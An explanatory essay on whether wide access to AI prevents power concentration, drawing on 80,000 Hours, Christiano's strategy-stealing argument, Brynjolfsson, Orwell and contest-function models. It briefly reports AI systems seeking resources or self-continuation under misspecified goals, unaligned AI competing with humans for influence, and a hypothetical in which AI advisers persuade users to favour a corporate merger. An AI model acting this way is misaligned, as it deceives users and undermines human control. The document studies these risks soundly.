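# Whether wide access to AI tools prevents the concentration of power

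## What is the power concentration objection, and what is the reply from wide access?

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will do people's work in their place, and want it to strengthen human abilities instead, while humans go on making the decisions. The power concentration objection is that this may be dangerous too, because a few people could use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. A common reply is that nobody will dominate if everyone has AI tools.

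### Augmentation and autonomous AI

Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person can do while they still make the decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old store associate at the hardware chain Home Depot, who uses an AI assistant at work. The assistant may supply a fact about a product, but Walinski decides what to tell the customer.

Autonomous AI carries out long tasks and makes decisions without a person approving each step. For example, a bank's system can read a loan application, check the applicant's income and debts, and grant or refuse the loan before any employee has looked at it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists loan approvals and job applicant screening among the things AI systems already do with minimal human involvement.

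The same model can augment people's work or automate it, depending more on how they use it than on the technology. If a loan officer accepts every recommendation without reading it, the lending decisions are effectively automated.

People who prefer augmentation usually worry that an AI system with a badly specified goal may select actions that bring it more resources or keep it running, because these help with almost any task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that such behaviour can do great harm even if the machine is not hostile. If a person has to approve each step, they have a chance to notice the behaviour and stop it. Augmentation also keeps employers and governments dependent on the people who work for them.

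But Sienicki and Sienicki treat harmful human use as a separate path to catastrophe that may begin with a system "working exactly as intended". Critics of augmentation raise this problem, since a human decision-maker is no safeguard when that person is the source of the danger.

### What power is, and who has it now

In this debate, power means influence over what other people can do. Economic power is control over money, jobs and goods. Political power is the ability to make rules and have them obeyed. Military power rests on force or the threat of it, and informational power is influence over what people know and believe. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and their epistemic and narrative kinds together roughly match informational power. People can use one form of power to gain another. For example, money pays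 for lobbying, and an army can seize a treasury. Equality in one form is therefore easily lost if another is very unequal.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how wealth and political power were distributed around September 2025. More than 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men were together worth around $1 trillion. Almost six billion people lived in countries without free and fair elections.

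Power is also fairly dispersed. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company's revenue reaches 1% of world GDP. 80,000 Hours calculates that Walmart, which has the largest revenue, is at about 0.6% ($680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion). Even that overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what a shop pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. 80,000 Hours also puts every country at a quarter of world GDP or less, which is slightly too low for the United States at market exchange rates.

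80,000 Hours uses "extreme" concentration to mean a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, which is far beyond any of this. The objection still holds at a lower level of concentration, because an actor able to override any coalition likely to form against it would already dominate, even if it left most decisions to others.

### The objection, step by step

1. People whom AI augments keep human motives, and some humans want to rule or exploit others.
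2. Their abilities grow as AI improves.
3. Greater abilities convert into greater power over other people.
4. Therefore a few augmented people could come to dominate everyone else.

The claim about motives requires only a few ambitious people. 80,000 Hours adds two reasons to expect them to rule badly. Those willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and rulers who start out with good intentions lose the incentive to serve anyone else once their position is secure.

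Hardly anyone disputes that abilities grow, but how far they will grow is less certain. According to the same profile, some important abilities, including persuasion, may turn out to have a low limit.

The step from ability to power needs more argument, because someone can have great ability without having power. A chess champion, for example, has no special hold over anyone. 80,000 Hours describes three routes to power. An actor might use AI to take over an existing institution, for instance by controlling an army's AI systems. It might grow so rich that it can influence governments or bypass them. Or it might damage other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, through secrecy, biased AI advice or personalised persuasion. The routes reinforce each other, since wealth makes a takeover easier and public confusion makes both harder to resist. All of this remains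 speculative, as 80,000 Hours concedes, and the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most.

Even if every step is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If two candidates for mayor each get an equally good AI speechwriter, both give better speeches but neither gains on the other. Growing ability leads to domination only if the growth is uneven, or if a small early lead widens by itself. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect both. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and a developer whose AI speeds up AI research could pull further ahead over time. The objection therefore depends on a premise about unequal gains from AI, which the reply from wide access is meant to rebut.

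### The reply, step by step

In conversation, people usually just reply that if everyone has AI, nobody can use it to dominate. The full argument rests on six premises.

1. The tools reach nearly everyone.
2. The tools that different people have are about equally good.
3. People can use them about equally well.
4. Defence holds against attack, so that a person or group with these tools can withstand another with the same tools.
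5. People can act together against someone who threatens them all.
6. Humans stay in the loop everywhere: every organisation, including the strongest, still needs people to make its decisions and carry them out.
7. Therefore nobody can use AI to dominate everyone else.

Reach, quality and skill together would make individuals roughly equal, but the argument also depends on how hard it is to defend against attacks and whether people can coordinate. If one person can wreck a water system in an afternoon and protecting it takes a hundred people a year, one malicious person can do serious harm to equally equipped neighbours. And ten thousand people who can each match any one employee of a large company still cannot match the company unless they can agree on what to do.

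The premise about humans in the loop concerns an easily overlooked protection. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler who could replace them with autonomous AI would no longer have to persuade them, and giving everyone a chatbot would not restore their leverage.

Defenders of the reply have some reason to hope that several of its premises will come true without special effort. 80,000 Hours, which regards extreme power concentration as one of the world's most pressing problems, lists developments that would make this more likely. Competition may keep giving ordinary customers smarter models. Progress may come to depend less on very expensive training runs, so more companies could reach the frontier. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may also peter out, which would let companies that are behind catch up.

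Defenders have more to prove than critics, though, because they conclude that nobody can dominate, which requires every route to be closed. Critics need only one workable route to conclude that a few people *could*. If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%.

That calculation is too crude to settle the question. The premises can be partly true, and strength in one may make up for weakness in another. For example, if defences were very strong, it would matter less that some people had better models. The premises are also linked. An organisation that no longer relies on people may gain an advantage in both attack and coordination at once, so if one premise fails, others could fail too.

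A more cautious defender can claim only that wide access makes domination less likely than narrow access would. This is much easier to support, and 80,000 Hours itself recommends sharing the best capabilities widely wherever that is safe. But it is a weaker answer, because a critic can accept it and still think the remaining danger is too great.

### Three meanings of "distributed AI"

Distributing AI can mean letting more people use it, own it, or help decide how it is built, so people who agree that AI should be "in everyone's hands" may want quite different things.

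ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026. Few technologies have had so many users, but all these users depend on one company, which sets the terms of the service and can withdraw it.

AI would have many owners if many separate parties each held a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and controlled the computers it runs on. Open-weight models make this possible for those with suitable hardware, because anyone can download their parameters. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines does not need the developer's permission to keep using it.

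The hospital still had no part in building the model. The developers chose its training data, goals and limits on behaviour, and although the hospital can train the model further, it starts from their choices. For many people to have a say, outsiders such as voters, legislators or users would need some real influence over those choices.

80,000 Hours proposes policies that bear on each meaning, though it doesn't group them this way. Sharing the best capabilities more widely would add users. Building new datacentres in democracies outside the United States would spread control over the computers. Requiring developers to disclose the documents that specify how their models should behave would let outsiders see the developers' choices, but wouldn't give them a vote on those choices.

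The profile also contains an invented scenario in which most people have AI but power still concentrates. By the early 2030s most citizens have personal AI advisers, usually weaker versions of models from two giant companies. When people ask about a proposed merger of the two companies, the advisers argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. The scenario shows that a large number of users is not enough for the reply to succeed, though it is not evidence that events will go this way.

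### How many people use AI, and how often

Of the six premises, reach is the easiest to check against current statistics. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Daily use was 12% in autumn 2025, according to a Gallup survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It also varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance used AI daily, compared with between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries it tracks.

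Even regular users spend little of their day on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It accounted for 6.3% of total US work hours in May 2026, according to a national tracker summarised in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

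Surveys of businesses find lower rates of AI use than surveys of workers. In the latest US Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to within six months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks, which is a stricter test than use a few times a year, and it counts a firm of three people as much as a firm of three thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

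Large firms are much more likely to use AI than very small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive rounds of the Bureau's survey up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

Comparisons over time need care because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", which immediately raised the numbers. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The 25.0% figure may partly reflect the new wording.

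Worldwide, the share of users is smaller. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains the usual measure, which is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from anonymised data on the use of its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access between countries. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The average was 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%, while the United States had 33.0%.

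On these numbers, the premise that the tools reach nearly everyone is not yet true if reach means use. It is more plausible if reach means availability, since anyone with a phone, a connection and a service that operates in their country can start today. The reply probably needs something between the two, because people who have never worked with AI may be slow to use it to defend themselves. Practice is very uneven so far. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues found in *AI and Time at Work* (2026) that 9% of US workers accounted for more than half of the hours AI saved.

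## Why might equal access to AI keep power balanced?

The most precise argument for expecting power to stay balanced if everyone had equally good AI tools comes from game theory. It was first made about contests between humans and AI systems.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined humans controlling 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controlling 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, humans should end up with 99% of the total. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group with similar resources has one that would gain it about as much influence. Christiano counts only "flexible" influence, which its holder can decide how to use later,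 like savings.

Nobody needs to know in advance which strategy is best. If the AI does well by buying farmland, the groups can buy farmland too.

The symmetry comes from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, players divide a prize into shares that add up to one. The shares depend on what everyone does and perhaps on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if a player's share never depends on who the player is. Suppose three of 300 players form a rival team.

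1. The other 297 players form 99 teams of three.
2. Each team chooses its actions by the same method as the rivals, including any use of chance, and independently of the other teams.
3. All 100 teams now play in the same way. Swapping any two of them would change nothing, so they must all have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to one, so each team expects 1/100.
5. The 297 players together therefore expect 99/100.

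For any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with slightly under two-thirds of the players is guaranteed only half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games such a coalition can get no more than half, so the guarantee cannot be improved.

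Against a company with 1% of the world's resources, the 99 teams do not have to coordinate with one another. This strengthens the argument that wide access keeps power balanced, since billions of people are unlikely to act as one. But each team has to be as well coordinated internally as the company.

They also can't copy a rival's plan if it is secret. Even when the plan is known, it may not suit them, because, as Taylor notes, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. A farming region without oil would gain nothing by copying an oil state's drilling programme. It would have to copy how the oil state makes the most of its resources, and Taylor leaves open how anyone could do that.

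The theorem has two further limits that matter more when all the players are human. It is about expected shares, so it allows a lottery in which one of the 100 teams wins everything. Christiano could accept that lottery because the winner would be human 99 times out of 100, but someone who fears domination by other humans could not, since one team is certain to dominate. Equal strategies make the contest fair, but a fair contest can still end with one winner, depending on how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result.

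Equal access also doesn't stop a majority from shutting out everyone else. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, outsiders get at most a thousandth of the prize on average, even though they had the same options.

### When the rivals are human

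Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden's comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, sorts most of them into two kinds: those that arise because some goals make it easier to gather influence than others, and those that arise because the real world, unlike Taylor's game, does not have a fixed prize.

Six of the eleven disadvantages matter mainly when the rival is an AI. It may be easier to build AI systems that pursue simple, checkable goals than ones that pursue what people really want, and the same may be true of institutions. Humans have to stay alive and keep their judgement free from manipulation to decide how to use their influence. Their values may also drift between generations, while an AI could keep its goals fixed. The sixth disadvantage involves strange reasoning about whether one is living in a simulation.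 Most of these disadvantages roughly cancel out between human rivals, who all need food and air, for example. The exception is the advantage of checkable goals, because a company can measure its profit every quarter, while a town that wants to remain a good place to live has no such measure.

The other five apply to humans with nearly full force:

- Some views are easier to spread than others. A slogan blaming foreigners for a shortage may travel faster than an accurate explanation.
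- Threats work best for those with least to lose. Someone willing to wreck a power grid can extract concessions from the people who depend on it.
- Reckless actors can move faster, as when a company skips safety tests to launch first.
- A group with one simple aim finds it easier to stay united than a broad opposition does.
- Most people want other things besides influence. They spend their money on housing and children, while the most ambitious spend theirs on gaining power.

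The last of these seems the most serious for the power concentration objection, because equal tools do nothing to equalise ambition.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI adviser could supply the strategy, but a person who follows advice without understanding the reasons for it is no longer really making the decision. So people aided by AI may have to choose between controlling their decisions and staying competitive. Christiano thought better AI could ease this tension by working out what its users would want on reflection. He also conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

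In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a harder version of the problem, in which a rival's values themselves give it an edge. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less and could in principle agree to. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle space, a locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse to do that, and would fall behind. They could not bargain with the locust either, because burning resources is what it wants.

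Carlsmith is talking about the very distant future, and real people are not like the locusts in the talk, but some of its other examples are familiar. A person who will not lie or exploit others has fewer strategies available than one who will. If two candidates have the same AI video generator and only one is willing to fake a scandal, that candidate has more options even though their tools are equal.

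If ruthless people gain an advantage despite equal access to AI, the obvious remedy is to restrict competition, for instance by banning the methods they use, as the law already does with fraud and violence. Carlsmith has in mind much broader restrictions, including limits on growth and military power, and he finds them frightening because enforcing them would take great power. A defender of wide access therefore can't fix every case where equal access fails to keep power balanced by adding more control without bringing back the danger of concentrated power.

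### The power of being needed

People can also hold power because others depend on their work. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers keep this power when AI augments their work, letting them do things they could not do before. Employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions. Workers lose this power when AI automates what they already do, because employers can then replace them.

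The Turing Trap is named after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this ideal has led too many researchers to build machines that imitate people. The trap is a stable situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position. A fully automated economy could still pay everyone generously, but the recipients could do little to resist if those who controlled the technology stopped paying.

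Part of the argument is that power has been spread among many people because knowledge has. No one person can hold more than a small fraction of the knowledge that even a medium-sized business needs. An employer cannot buy an experienced nurse's judgement and keep it after she leaves. But once knowledge is in digital form, one owner can buy it, copy it and combine it with everyone else's. Some AI tools that augment workers therefore protect workers' power less than they appear to. An assistant that records how the best staff solve problems helps them today, but it also moves their knowledge into something the employer owns.

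Brynjolfsson points out that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, even as machines transformed work. He does not think this guarantees that wages will keep rising. Average real wages for Americans with only a high-school education fell over the four decades before he wrote, and he blames changes in technology more than any other single cause. He also expects markets to favour automation too strongly, partly because managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to invent new products.

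*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between augmentation and automation is vague and that economists have not tested it enough. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots, but the paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. A tool that augments some workers can also disadvantage others. Satellite navigation helped new taxi drivers but made experienced drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable.

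Even if the distinction holds now, it may not last. Carlsmith expects that human labour will eventually become wildly uncompetitive with AI, and that keeping people important to the economy would then require severe limits on competition. Brynjolfsson's argument also addresses only one premise of the reply, that every organisation still needs people. Wide access to AI does not by itself make that premise true.

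### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult such bombs were to make. He proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical", and rifles, muskets and hand grenades "inherently democratic".

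Orwell's main example was the flintlock musket, which was effective but simple enough to make almost anywhere. He credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so even poorly equipped peoples could fight for independence. He thought every later advance in weapons favoured the state. By his count, five countries could wage large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945.

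Orwell acknowledged exceptions to this rule, and a few examples of revolutions and wars of independence are not enough to show that weapons were the main cause of political change. But the rule raises two questions about AI. The first is how much it costs to make. The second is whether it can be countered, because Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

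AI is like the rifle in that anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, but like the battleship in that only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Open-weight models are closer to the rifle, because people can copy them and carry them across borders, and their makers cannot take them back. However, a rich man needs other people to fire more than one rifle at a time, whereas someone with enough computers can run a million copies of a model. And if stronger models can block whatever weaker ones attempt, wide access to the weaker ones may not keep power balanced.

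The balance may also change over time. In *The Quick vs. the Strong*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people with little power use new technology more efficiently, but powerful organisations have more power for it to multiply. Governments and large corporations, for example, came to use the internet for surveillance, censorship and control over what users can do. Ordinary people's early gains from AI are therefore weak evidence about who will gain in the end.

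Making a powerful technology cheap can also be dangerous. A cheap atomic bomb would have dispersed power without making anyone safe. Orwell thought that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, or might have "plunged us back into barbarism".

### Who should control AI?

The computing industry has its own version of Orwell's story, which Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, retells in *All Watched Over* (2026). In the 1960s, computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many on the left saw them as instruments of the military. A group of Californian hobbyists believed that small, cheap computers could liberate people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

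Barak wants AI to be similarly decentralised, but he admits that it is currently moving towards centralisation. Scaling laws describe the observed pattern that more intelligent models take more computing power, data and electricity to build. AI systems are therefore growing larger and more expensive, and the few organisations that can afford them might capture all the value they create. Barak worries that concentration of power could be the "default path".

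He argues that people can choose otherwise. Legislators and institutions can give up some efficiency to protect individual autonomy, and he thinks no single party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Some people would entrust AI to a government or one careful company for safety's sake. He replies that real threats, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, have often been used to justify taking away too much freedom. This is a good argument against assuming that concentration is inevitable or safe, but it doesn't identify a force that would push towards decentralisation, as cheaper and smaller computers did for the hobbyists.

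Barak wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who made a similar argument in a podcast interview in August 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* that Altman feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He argued that fear of AI escaping human control could lead to this, if frightened people agreed to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He also predicted a boom in small businesses, but acknowledged that AI was changing the economy more slowly than he had expected.

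TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* interpreted Altman as opposing government regulation. That is probably too simple, because Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that he welcomed a federal AI safety framework three weeks later. Altman had also accepted in *Our principles* (April 2026) that OpenAI might sometimes have to give up some of its users' "empowerment" for "resilience".

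In the same document, Altman makes the case for wide access. He wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI aims to put general AI in as many hands as possible. He added that access is not enough, and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* points out that he left out a world of many competing providers. OpenAI could remain at the centre of the future Altman describes, and its strongest models are still closed.

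Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, defends a more modest aim in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He wants no actor or small group to be able to dominate the rest. He does not want the most radical decentralisation possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. His model is the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against one another. That requires rivals strong enough to check each other, just as Taylor's proof requires teams as large as the one they face.

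## When does a small advantage become dominance?

When people have equally good tools, whether power stays balanced depends partly on how much an advantage in resources helps. A company that advertises twice as much as its rival might win slightly more customers, twice as many, or nearly all of them. Economists describe these possibilities with contest functions, formulas that use all the rivals' resources to calculate each one's chance of winning or share of the prize.

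### The ratio form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two main kinds of formula, which he thought could describe wars, elections, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. The older one, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, is the ratio form:

p1 = r1^m / (r1^m + r2^m)

Here r1 and r2 are the resources two rivals put into the contest, such as money, soldiers or computing power. The result, p1, is the first rival's chance of winning, or its share if the prize can be divided. The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning.

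When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle. Someone who buys twice as many tickets as the only other player has about a 67% chance of winning. With the same advantage, the chance rises to 80% when m is 2 and 97% when m is 5.

*Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) calls contests with a low m "noisy" because luck strongly affects who wins. If m is close to zero, the outcome is a lottery in which resources make no difference. If m is extremely high, the contest resembles an auction in which the highest bidder is certain to win and even the losers must pay their bids.

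The formula's result can be read as either a party's chance of winning or its share of what is won. If it is a chance, one party can still end up with everything even when all have equal chances, as in the lottery that Taylor's theorem allows.

### One strong actor against ninety weak ones

With more than two rivals, each one's chance of winning is still its resources raised to the power m, divided by the sum of that quantity for all rivals. Suppose one actor has 10 units of resources and 90 people have 1 unit each, so that together the people have nine times as much as the actor.

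If m is 2 and the people act separately, the actor's 10 units count as 100 and each person's unit counts as 1. The actor's chance is 100 out of 190, or about 53%. If the people pool everything, their 90 units count as 8,100, and the actor's chance falls to about 1%.

They could also form nine groups of ten, like the teams in Taylor's proof. Each group would then match the actor, so the actor's chance of winning would be 10% at any level of decisiveness.

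| Decisiveness (m) | Actor's chance if the 90 act separately | In nine groups of ten | If they pool everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 10% | less than 0.01% |

Pooling their efforts makes no difference to the people when m is exactly 1. When m is below 1, they do better acting separately, because many small efforts have more effect than one large effort of the same total size. When m is above 1, being numerous protects them only if they can combine their efforts, which takes trust and organisation as well as good tools.

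At a decisiveness of 2, whether the actor dominates depends on whether a coalition forms. If none does, the actor has better than even odds despite holding only a tenth of the total resources.

### How a tool for everyone can favour the leader

In the difference form, the result depends on how many more units one side has, instead of how many times more:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(r1 - r2)))

Here, exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The parameter k is this formula's version of decisiveness and sets how much each unit of a lead counts.

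Suppose k is 0.5 and one company has 10 units against a rival's 9. The leader's chance of winning is 62%. Now both companies get an AI tool that makes them ten times as productive, so the contest becomes 100 against 90. The leader is still a ninth larger than its rival, but its lead has grown from 1 unit to 10, which raises its chance of winning to 99%. A tool that helps everyone in equal proportion can therefore favour the leader.

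The same thing can happen to the 90 people if they act separately. When k is 0.5, the actor with 10 units has a 50% chance of beating them, and doubling everybody's resources raises that to 99%. If the people had pooled their resources, they would already have been very likely to win, and the doubling would have slightly improved their chances instead.

In the ratio form, multiplying everyone's resources by the same number changes nobody's chance of winning. But a tool may also add a fixed amount to what each person has. For example, an AI model that explains tenancy law may be worth about as much to a poor tenant as to a rich one. If a tool adds 10 units to each company in the example, the contest becomes 20 against 19. The leader's chance falls from 55% to 53% in the ratio form with m at 2, and stays at 62% in the difference form. Wide access does most to equalise power when the tool adds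 similar amounts to everyone and the outcome depends on ratios.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like a battle on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything at all, while in the difference form it keeps something, because the victor would find it hard to find and seize everything.

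That protection weakens as the stronger side grows. With k at 0.5, someone who commits nothing keeps 27% against a rival with 2 units, but less than 1% against a rival with 10. If AI makes searching and surveillance cheap, hiding may protect people less than it has.

### Ambition and the decision to fight

So far we have taken each side's resources as given, but rivals also choose how much to put into a contest. Hirshleifer assumed that each rival weighs the effort it spends against the expected gain. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 to both sides and k is 0.04. If neither side has armed, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about 1, which only offsets the unit of effort, so neither side gains by arming. They split the prize equally and spend nothing on arms.

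If a new technology made every unit of effort twice as effective for both sides, the first unit would be worth 2 and still cost 1. Each side would then have a reason to arm, even though the technology favoured neither. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses this model in full and finds that advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict but can also, less often, end it.

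In Hirshleifer's other example, both sides have the same abilities, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The keener side spends about 66 units. The other side gives up, because keeping up would take more resources than it could expect to gain, and it keeps about 7% of the prize. In the same way, people with little interest in power might give way to an ambitious neighbour, even if they all had the same AI model.

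### When armed rivals stay balanced without a ruler

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked when anarchy among rivals can last. By anarchy he meant an arrangement in which rivals take resources and hold them against one another, with no higher authority to keep order. His examples include gangs in Chicago during Prohibition and miners defending their claims in the California gold rush. He argued that modern states have law inside their borders but that relations between them are still mainly anarchic.

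He found that anarchy can last only if two conditions hold:

- Decisiveness is low enough that fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, so each further unit of effort adds much less than the one before.
- Every participant's income is above the minimum it needs to survive.

If anarchy breaks down, it may give way to a hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, like fish feeding in the open sea. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) note in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation* that Hirshleifer assumed m was below 1 in his model of two rivals.

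Low decisiveness helps the weak partly because they often fight harder. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that a poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into conflict. It may therefore gain on a richer rival, which pulls ahead only when decisiveness is high enough. UCLA's tribute page, *Jack Hirshleifer*, quotes his conclusion that conflict can become "an income-equalizing process". He also thought peace was more likely when the stakes were small or technology favoured defence.

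*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) presents a contrasting model, in which decisiveness affects how intense a war becomes but not whether peace lasts. In the model, peace lasts only if the poorest team has a large enough share of resources that it does not prefer to fight. If too many teams divide a limited resource, this condition fails even when their shares are equal.

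Hirshleifer studied whether rivals who are already competing by force can all survive, while the Mali model is about whether anyone would start a war. Together, the two results suggest that making conflict less decisive may not be enough if some people are left with very little. Wide access to AI could help by raising the incomes of the poorest, but it could do harm if it made fighting more decisive.

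### How a lead compounds

A small advantage in one contest may not matter much unless the winner can use the prize to become stronger before the next one. A company might spend its profits on computers, run more AI on them, and earn larger profits. A developer might also use its best model to help build a better one.

de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, simulated players who fight their neighbours on a grid. Each player stakes some of its resources, the winner takes the loser's stake, and both carry what they have left into later rounds. They call contests "rich-rewarding" when m is 1 or more and "poor-rewarding" when it is less.

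An example shows why 1 is the dividing line. One player stakes 2 units and the other stakes 1, so the richer player can win 1 unit or lose 2.

- At m = 1, it wins two times in three. Its gains and losses cancel out on average.
- At m = 2, it wins 80% of the time and gains an average of 0.4 units per contest.
- At m = 0.5, it wins about 59% of the time and loses an average of 0.24 units, because its more frequent wins are too small to make up for its losses.

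Suppose instead that two companies divide a market according to the ratio form and put everything they earn into the next year's contest. One starts with 10 units and the other with 9, so the leader has 53% of the total. If m is 2, the leader's share rises to 55% after one year, then to 60%, 70%, 84% and 97% over the next four. If m is 1, it stays at 53%, and if m is 0.5, it falls towards 50%. If the companies also keep some of their old resources, the shares move in the same direction but more slowly.

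Luck can concentrate power even when m is exactly 1. If two players repeatedly stake half of what they have, neither gains on average, but one of them eventually ends up with almost everything. The richer player is more likely to win, with a 53% chance if they start with 53% of the resources. Equal tools would not prevent this, because a fair contest doesn't restore what a player has already lost.

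These calculations don't account for rivals choosing how much to compete. Eggert and colleagues studied rivals who plan ahead and share a resource, such as a fishery, that they can either help to maintain or try to seize. In the long run, the rivals neither put everything into fighting nor disarm completely, and they cooperate more when the outcome is less sensitive to aggression. But this result assumes that decisiveness, m, is low. With three rivals, m must be below one-half, and with 101, below one-hundredth. The result therefore offers little reassurance about contests in which a small lead is decisive.

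### Which distributions of power last

In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, Papazyan (2024) studied how power changes hands over generations. Each player inherits some power, which gradually declines, and can spend resources to build more. Building it quickly takes disproportionately more resources than building it slowly. The players then compete for a prize, and the difference form gives each player's chance of winning.

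Only three kinds of distribution of power are stable, meaning that society returns to them after a small disturbance: everyone has equal power, a few oligarchs have equal power and the rest have none, or one dictator has all of it. Any other distribution drifts towards one of these, and the starting point determines which.

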